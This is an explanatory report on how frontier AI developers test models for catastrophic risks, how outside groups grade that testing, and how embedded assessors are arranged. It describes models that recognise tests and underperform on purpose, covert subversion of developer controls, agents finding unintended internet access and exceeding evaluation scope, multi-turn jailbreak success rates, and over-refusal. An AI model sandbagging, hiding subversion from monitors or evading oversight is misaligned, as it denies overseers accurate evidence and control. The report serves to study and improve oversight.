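Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a fair comparison. First, the quantities must be comparable. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail this requirement. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately. In most tests, software or another AI model judges whether an attack succeeded, and this judge is often a poor substitute for the real criterion.

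Suppose two models each give dangerous answers to 10% of requests, and the judge overlooks half of the dangerous answers that begin with a warning. If the first model always begins with a warning and the second never does, their reported rates will be 5% and 10% respectively, although they are equally dangerous. Testing with more prompts would not correct this false difference and would make it look more certain.

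Test results also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, when attackers could send one message. When they could send several, the range for the same models was 7.89% to 88.30%. The models' ranking also changed, so a buyer who relied on the single-message ranking to choose the safest model might have chosen the wrong one.

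Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company on the problem with single prompts: "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

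Its example is a user who seeks help with a romance scam by claiming to be looking for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal the plan. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and react to each answer, then failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

A conversation with a simulated user tests escalation better than a single prompt does, but readers can't compare the results directly with single-prompt scores, because each extra message gives the model another chance to fail. A simulated user that tries only obvious approaches will also miss those a patient criminal would try.

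Anthropic also criticises refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about biology gets a perfect score but is useless to biologists. The company wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also wants them to check AI judges against human experts. Its published examples concern scams and self-harm more than catastrophes, but the same advice applies to weapons tests.

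### Models that recognise the test

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If a dangerous model recognises tests and behaves well in them, repeating the tests hardly helps. Suppose one dangerous model in ten would recognise every test and pass it, while acceptable models always pass. Even a million clean runs could then reduce the odds that a model is dangerous at most tenfold.

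A positive control doesn't solve this problem if the control model doesn't try to hide the dangerous ability. Testers might find the ability in the control every time and still miss it in a model that deliberately underperforms. Kaur points out that *q*₁ would then be too high, so the formula would overestimate how much the null result is worth. A stricter control would be a model trained to conceal the ability during tests.

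There is little evidence so far that models underperform on their own initiative. AISI found no cases in more than 2,700 test transcripts, which by the rule for clean runs means the rate is at most about 0.1% of transcripts. This limit holds only if the transcripts were independent and AISI's monitors, which struggled with complex tasks, never missed a case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes why a model might underperform, for example to improve its chances of release or avoid closer monitoring. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make them harder to recognise as tests, but admits that its measures of recognition are imperfect.

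Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the effect depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. A model that believes it is in a hacking exercise, for instance, might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

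Models that scored better in those tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each one would misbehave. For a catastrophic risk, a correct ranking isn't enough, because the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to release.

Comparing tests with real use is probably the best available way to check whether a model's results are distorted because it recognises that it is being tested. This works well for behaviour that occurs often, such as ignoring a warning. But a developer can't use it to check whether a weapons test that found nothing was right, because the first reliable evidence that it was wrong might be an attack.

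## What do companies publish about coverage, and how do outsiders grade it?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a company's tests for catastrophic risks, because the company keeps the unprotected model and many of the test questions private. They mostly have to judge coverage from what the company writes. Four kinds of document matter most:

| Document | Who reads it | What it must contain about the tests |
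|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Whatever the company chooses, unless a law sets a minimum |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anyone; outside reviewers examine some of them | Under Anthropic's own policy, an argument about how much risk its models pose overall |
| Model report under the EU Code | The EU's AI Office, in confidence | The risks the company identified, its evaluations and their results, and its reasons for releasing the model |
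| Disclosure under California's SB 53 | Anyone; a state emergency office also gets summaries about internal use | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played |

A system card describes one release, while a risk report combines evidence about several models and describes the protections around them. Risk reports therefore suit questions that can't be answered with a single test, such as how often models recognise that they are being tested.

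The EU reports should be the most informative about how deeply companies test. For each relevant evaluation, a company has to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the testers' prompts and the model's responses, and more on request. These let an official see whether a "cyber evaluation" was a simulated break-in or a quiz. The public doesn't get these samples. A company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

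California's disclosure is public but less detailed. A company may put it in the system card, and the law sets no minimum level of detail. The law does allow fines when a company violates its own safety framework, though a framework that promises tests "as appropriate" is hard to violate. The nonprofit SaferAI, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but warns that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

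### A detailed report and a thin one

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 is among the more detailed. A reader can count the tests for each kind of weapon, see which threshold each test informs, and judge whether enough people took part in the exercises. A reader can also see what is missing, such as attacks on the biology classifiers.

Apple's 2024 technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence gives little detail about what its red-teaming covered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Apple described manual and automatic red-teaming, with internal and external participants, but named no risk areas and gave no results.

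Apple's models were much weaker than the best models of the time, so Apple probably had less to test. But readers would have learned more from one sentence explaining why it considered weapons tests unnecessary than from its description of the methods.

Amazon's disclosures fell in between. The company listed safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness as red-teaming topics. These topics are so broad that a test for leaked passwords and a test for help with cyberattacks could both count as "security".

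### Marking the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. Sixteen companies had signed, ending with Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

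Two researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

The average company met 52% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. They scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images usually got full marks automatically.

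The paper's main text gives Anthropic 83% as well, but Anthropic's marks in the appendix add up to 24 out of 30, which is 80%.

On red-teaming, the average was only 35%. Two of the three indicators ask whether the company red-teams with its own staff and with outsiders. To meet the other, "Red teaming coverage of risks", a company's red-teaming must provide "full coverage of the risk areas outlined in the voluntary commitments". Those areas are weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and societal risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. The reasons for the marks of seven large companies show how the researchers applied the criterion:

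| Company | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The system card for its o1 model covers every area under external red-teaming |
| Anthropic | Yes | It described red-teaming for national security, CBRN, and trust and safety |
| Google | No | Its Gemini report leaves out system interaction and tool use |
| Meta | No | No evidence on self-replication or tool use |
| Amazon | No | No evidence on self-replication or tool use |
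| Microsoft | No | Its red-teaming toolkit leaves out autonomy and self-replication |
| Nvidia | No | Too little on areas such as CBRN and cyber |

Anthropic may well have deserved to pass, but the reason given in the table doesn't justify it. That reason doesn't mention self-replication or tool use, and Google, Meta and Amazon failed for omitting one or both. Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic under a different indicator with publishing tests of autonomous replication, so some evidence for that area existed. They cite nothing from Anthropic about the control of physical systems.

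Two of the failures are also less informative than they look. The researchers judged Google by Gemini 1.0, a model from December 2023, although Google had released newer versions by the end of 2024. They judged Microsoft by the risk areas in PyRIT, a toolkit for automating attacks, but a toolkit's list of categories is weak evidence of what a company tested.

### What a yes or a no leaves out

Even a well-supported yes shows only which areas a developer tested, not how thoroughly. Suppose a careless developer sends its model one prompt in each of the five areas. A careful developer has biologists work with its model for six months and runs realistic cyberattacks, but never tests self-replication. If full coverage means only testing every area, the careless developer passes and the careful one fails, although the careful one knows far more about its model's dangers. A yes also doesn't show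 whether the safeguards were on or which version of the model the testers used.

Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no marks lose information, but they reasonably chose them to make the scoring less subjective. Even with yes-or-no marks, their two markers initially disagreed on about a quarter of them, and would probably have disagreed more often about how deep the testing was.

A grade of "no" doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing any evidence. For example, the US government tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, but Anthropic didn't publish the results.

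If a company doesn't report a test, the probability that it ran the test depends on how much of its testing it usually publishes. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company tested for self-replication, then finds no mention of the test. If the company publishes 60% of the tests it runs, the probability falls to about 29%. If it publishes 95%, the probability falls to about 5%. A missing test in a long, detailed system card is therefore more worrying than the same omission in a two-page announcement.

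Companies' own claims of compliance don't prove that they complied, either. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure, but they still gave Meta the point because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is enough, and that companies report on them regularly. They cite as a good example a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about it. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check, although it is still the company's own account.

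### Grading the tests themselves

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, and grades more than breadth. One of its six domains, risk assessment, covers the tests that nine companies ran on their flagship models. The indicators in this domain are dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and bug bounties.

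The institute collected public documents and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. It then gave the evidence to seven experts. Each graded only the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed because they had published little that the panel could assess.

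The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for finding gaps:

- *Automated AI research*: xAI published no data at all, which one reviewer called one of its "gaping holes". Another praised Anthropic's tests in this area.
- *Manipulation*: Meta had no tests. Its own framework leaves this risk out too.
- *Overall breadth*: two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks.
- *Detail*: Google DeepMind's model cards were less specific than those of the other two leaders.

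One reviewer on the panel also criticised companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they choose which risks to cover. The second criticism is too strong for OpenAI, which publishes five criteria for that choice, but it is fairer to companies that list risks without giving reasons.

Three problems affected nearly all the companies, including the leaders. The panel found no uplift trials for the flagship models in the index. Less than a week after the index stopped accepting evidence, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card, which included two small exercises it called uplift trials. Someone reading the index in July could therefore have misunderstood Anthropic's latest practice. Any grade for a fast-moving company goes out of date quickly, but a clear closing date lets readers check what has changed since.

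The panel also found almost no independent review of the companies' own evaluations. Outside testers examined some models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered them payment, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Payment doesn't make a result wrong, but when testers are paid, the company should disclose who paid them and who could stop publication.

The remaining problem was internal use. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to its own staff's use of models, and it acknowledged that some of these tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face, weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, confirmed this gap.

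Readers can't tell from a C+ alone whether a company tested everything moderately well or did excellent work on biology and nothing on manipulation. The Future of Life Institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. It has to assume official company reports are truthful because it can't verify each claim.

### Grading the promises

In a December 2025 study, SaferAI graded 12 companies' safety policies rather than their tests. It scored each company's safety framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

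The criteria most relevant to breadth come under risk identification, where the median score was 16%. They cover how a company classifies known risks, whether it looks for unknown ones through open-ended red-teaming, and how it works out the steps from a risk to a harm. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. They named familiar categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks but described no process for detecting a new threat.

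A company with a near-zero score may still do open-ended testing. OpenAI, for instance, had outsiders explore GPT-4o's speech mode. But a company that hasn't promised such testing can drop it when a release date is close, and outsiders will have no commitment to point to. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring its signatories to do open-ended testing.

The companies could score much higher by copying each other. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median, and 47% for risk identification. At least one company has already made each of these stronger promises, so they are commercially possible. But the whole industry is weak at identifying risks, since even the best practices combined would earn less than half the marks in that category.

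The percentages depend heavily on the standard used. Seven months after SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, the panel for the *AI Safety Index* gave it a B−. The two ratings differ widely even though they are not independent, since the panel used indicators from SaferAI. Anthropic had rewritten the framework in between, but SaferAI also measured it against industries with decades of practice, while the panel used its own judgement. Neither rating measures how much of the risk Anthropic's tests cover.

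SaferAI acknowledges that it scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that clearly promised to run a poor test could therefore score higher than one that said nothing about a good test. Several of the companies have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are now a better guide to common weaknesses than to current rankings.

### A checklist for reporting one kind of test

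A narrower approach is to specify what a company should report about each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, do this for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their checklist has six parts:

1. *Relevance*: the threat model, an example question with an answer, and the scores that would show or rule out a dangerous ability.
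2. *Construction and grading*: the number and type of questions, how the testers scored them, and how they checked the graders, whether human or AI.
3. *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques for drawing out its ability.
4. *The model's results*: typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. *The human baseline*: who the people were, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human group, the company should explain why and offer another comparison.
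6. *Interpretation*: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test and that this is below the level of concern. A reader could use the checklist to ask whether the model refused some questions, whether 60% was the average or the best of ten runs, and whether the company set the level before it saw the score, since any of the answers could change the conclusion.

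The last part is the most unusual, because few companies would volunteer that staff had two days to interpret the results or that one of their biologists disagreed with the conclusion. Such facts would often be more useful to readers than a more precise score.

McCaslin and colleagues also discuss tests that companies have altered. OpenAI, for example, turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for its o3 report. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can compare the result with other companies' scores only if OpenAI documents what it changed.

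STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could get full marks for a clear report on ten easy questions. It could also report one biological benchmark perfectly and run no chemical tests, because the checklist covers only the tests in the report. Red-teaming and uplift trials fall outside the main criteria, although they often provide better evidence. STREAM is therefore most useful for judging the depth and conditions of a given test, and judging breadth requires a separate list of domains and routes.

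The paper illustrates its scoring with an invented report card, and leaves real reports to the separate comparison *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

### How much can a company safely publish?

The strongest reason to publish is that the company has a financial interest in the result. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. AI companies likewise design many of their own tests, set the pass mark and decide whether to release the product. Detailed reports also let other researchers find mistakes and help governments avoid too much or too little caution.

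Companies have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker. A list of the biology questions a model answered well would show which parts of an attacker's project the model could help with, and a description of the best elicitation methods would explain how to get that help.

Publishing a test can also make its scores less reliable. Once the questions and answers are online, developers may train later models on them, even by accident. A higher score might then mean only that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem.

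But these reasons cover only a small part of what companies leave out. Publishing the number of questions, the model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the time before release would not help anyone make a weapon or help a model memorise the answers. Even for the protection of model weights, where secrecy has an obvious purpose, Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had published enough to meet each indicator.

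McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The EU's confidential model reports work similarly, except that the public may never learn what the AI Office thought of them.

California's law instead lets a company remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a removed passage was dangerous or only embarrassing.

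A confidential annex could also work for the bank's twenty routes to fraud, or a developer's twenty routes to a biological weapon. The developer would give the full list to a government institute and publish only the number of routes it had tested, nineteen of the twenty, with the conditions and length of the tests. The institute would need to check the list as well as the tests. It should state publicly what it saw, who paid for the review, and whether it thought any important route was missing.

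## Who decides that the testing was sufficient, and by what standard?

In the United States and Europe, no public body has to approve a frontier model before its release, so the developer decides whether its own testing was sufficient. Outsiders gained more access in 2026, but mostly on terms the developer had agreed to.

### The decision inside the company

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but it can't stop a release itself. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

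OpenAI can also change the standard. When the current framework came out, The Decoder reported that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a release would not show that OpenAI's own tests covered the ways its model could cause harm, though OpenAI may be right that holding back achieves little once a similar model is on the market.

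Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework gave the review to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council.

These insiders know the models best, but their companies lose money when a release is late. A board is only a partial check, because directors depend on what the staff show them. If the bank's directors read that 500 fraud attempts all failed, they may not think to ask how many of the twenty routes the testers tried. Staff could help by listing the untested routes alongside the results.

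Insiders sometimes decide against the company's commercial interest. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a phase of training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Ruling a danger out, or keeping it under control

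A developer can justify a release with two kinds of argument. In a rule-out argument, the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability and so doesn't need the strongest protections. Anthropic argued this way when it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In a safety case, it accepts that the model may have the ability and argues that safeguards and conditions of use keep the risk acceptable.

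A rule-out has to hold for every route that matters. If the bank has a 95% chance of giving the correct result for each of its twenty routes, and its errors are independent, the chance that all twenty results are correct is only about 36%. Routes missing from the list weaken the argument further.

The argument also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI tells evaluators that claims about a model's abilities are "only as strong as the elicitation behind them". Its example is GPT-5.5, whose results on the company's cyber ranges depended on the harness, the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of its work. A standard harness helps evaluators compare models, but it can make a model look less capable than it would be for an attacker with better software.

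As models improve, developers can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. After OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it could justify using the model only by relying on safeguards. In September 2026 the company published its plans for safety cases covering the training of frontier models. By November it had also introduced staged safety reviews, which can prevent harm inside the company as well. But if the same people use the same list of risks at each stage, they can miss the same danger every time.

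A safety case can also fail because of poor coverage, even when it combines many safeguards. Suppose the bank has three protections against fraud, each of which stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of attempts use a route that none of the three was designed for, at least 20 in 1,000 get through, although each protection may still stop 90% of attempts overall. The bank can discover this only by testing that route against all three protections together.

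The four claims that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive AI, is examining at OpenAI show how the parts of a safety case can depend on each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from OpenAI's announcement. They concern subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to defeat its developer's controls:

1. Training gave models no incentive to subvert.
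2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the fourth claim is false, the second and third become much weaker, since the models may have hidden any subversion from testers. The third also depends on how much of the internal use OpenAI monitors. So the four claims aren't independent reasons to trust the models.

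### Writing down the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) proposes, as a partial remedy, that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Examples include the assumptions that the threat models are comprehensive, that success or failure on the stand-in tasks predicts the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

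For the bank, this would mean writing: "We assume that these twenty are the only serious routes to fraud, that a message which fools our clerk would fool other clerks, and that no criminal will get more out of the assistant than our testers did." A fraud investigator who read this could name a twenty-first route. If the bank reported only its 500 refusals, the investigator would have nothing specific to challenge.

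Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and a developer could copy the same paragraph into every report. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that regulators should halt development if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. They also think that developers can't currently justify many of them, so the rule would probably stop much of the work on frontier models. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but a government that wants development to continue needs an intermediate response, such as limiting who may use the model until the developer has tested the doubtful assumption.

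### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
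| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; also its monitors, under a preliminary agreement | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's models and Goodfire's own analysis software |

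Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the company because outsiders used to arrive too late, and it applies this argument to the Hugging Face break-in. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model.

Transluce's task comes closest to judging coverage. OpenAI's alignment tests check for behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce will assess how well the tests capture these behaviours, so it could report missing tests as well as failed ones. METR can also look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, but the first phase of its work covers only one training run.

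None of the published scopes includes help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, criminal use of a model for cyberattacks, or a model's ability to automate AI research. The assessors are therefore not examining any of the three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Transluce's work touches on manipulation, but as misbehaviour by the model rather than as something propagandists use the model for.

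Starting with alignment makes sense after a summer in which agents attacked other organisations. Other outside groups test some of the missing domains. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's offensive cyber abilities and its ability to plan laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) record of outside tests lists SecureBio for biological risks and Pattern Labs for hacking and evasion.

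Those testers get much less time, though. SecureBio agreed on five business days to test Astra before its release and received four, according to NPR. It had to reduce the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. SecureBio may not need to work on site to run a set of virology questions, but an outsider who wants to judge whether OpenAI chose the right questions would need access to its full list of routes and time to study it.

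### How independent are the assessors?

After Anthropic pledged in September to host embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that, and Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

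NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with people OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

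Limiting assessors' conversations with employees can reduce coverage, because employees may know about problems that no test covers. In May, for example, an OpenAI team noticed agents finding unintended ways to reach the internet. An assessor who sees only the approved tests may never learn of such a problem or know to ask for the relevant records.

The arrangements also differ in funding. Transluce isn't taking payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments but has received model access and free usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

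In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, including to training and staff. That would let Accenture see more than OpenAI's assessors do, but Accenture was already running a joint business group with Anthropic when it was named.

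A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that rule because of its joint business with Anthropic. If Accenture's evaluators found that Anthropic had skipped an important test, publishing the finding could damage that business. Accenture's evaluators may be honest and capable, but readers need a way to tell, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the conflict.

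Unpaid evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR acknowledges that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies because it needs access to their unreleased models, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with the companies' employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection to the companies would leave very few qualified evaluators.

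Goodfire's position is harder to classify. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but if it mostly helps OpenAI fix problems, the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent judge.

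Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, so an AI company paying its evaluator is not unusual in itself. But the law requires many companies to have an audit, and professional standards specify what the accountants should examine. An AI company that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can choose another or use none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

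### What the assessors may publish

The terms of publication have improved unevenly. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August. According to a Reuters report on CNA, staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

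A reader of such a summary can't know whether the missing parts would change its conclusions. METR had a better arrangement for its report on the risks of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026. It could state that, unless it noted otherwise, nothing the companies removed was important to its conclusions.

The November agreements move back toward that standard. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what material it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

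A more worrying restriction bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI control over some of the most useful evidence. Apollo can at least disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the main model in the July attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another internal model, its public report couldn't include that finding. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is an improvement because directors will get evidence that OpenAI's management hasn't edited.

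Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI control so much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce's published terms support the factual part of the complaint, since OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

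The assessment would still be useful, because a report explaining why Apollo couldn't answer one of its four questions would show the board and the public where the safety case lacks evidence. But OpenAI or a careless reader could treat the unanswered question as a finding that there was no problem.

### Why companies limit access

OpenAI says it withholds information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks and the need to protect intellectual property. AI companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals, according to the Reuters report. The fear is reasonable because many evaluators work with several companies and a training method could be worth billions of dollars.

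Outside testing can also be dangerous. After models went beyond the scope of one of AISI's cyber evaluations, OpenAI called for tighter monitoring and clear conditions for stopping such tests. An unprotected model on an evaluator's poorly secured computers could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

OpenAI also defends the arrangement by saying it is new. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

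These reasons justify secure devices, background checks and a ban on publishing training methods, which protect secrets directly. They don't explain why an assessor should be unable to publish how many tests it reviewed or which risks it couldn't examine, or why biology testers got less than a week. A company can protect its secrets just as well during a twenty-day test, although it may have to delay the release.

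Anthropic already lets different outsiders review different parts of its argument. METR reviewed the sections on high-stakes misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and MCNAIR later reviewed the company's judgement on chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1. Reviewers of a written argument see less of the company than embedded staff do, but they can cover more risk domains and question whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions.

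Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so neither company could shorten the test or edit the results. The evaluators still couldn't see the companies' internal tests, so they could judge the models but not how fully the developers had tested them.

### What governments can check

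Suppose a bank's policy requires it to test one route to fraud each year. An auditor confirms that the bank tested one route, kept the records and gave them to the board. The bank passes the audit, although nineteen other routes remain untested. To judge coverage, the auditor would have to examine the policy itself and be free to say that one route is too few.

Public bodies differ in whether they can do this:

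| Arrangement | Can it compel a developer? | Can it judge coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | In the areas it tests itself |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | No | In the areas it tests itself |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, though mostly in private |
| White House accord | No | Only if the company gives its auditor that task |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yes | Depends on the standard the auditors apply |

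CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that allowed access to models before and after release. The UK's AISI also relies on developers' cooperation. Both have technical staff who can design their own tests instead of checking whether a company followed its policy. For example, AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 exposed a serious gap in the model's safeguards.

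A government test that finds nothing is less informative about coverage, because neither CAISI nor AISI is entitled to see everything the developer tested. CAISI might confirm that a model is weak at hacking without knowing whether the company had tested for manipulation. Access can also end without any stated failure by the institute or the developer, as AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 did. Neither institute can block a release on the grounds that its staff had too little time.

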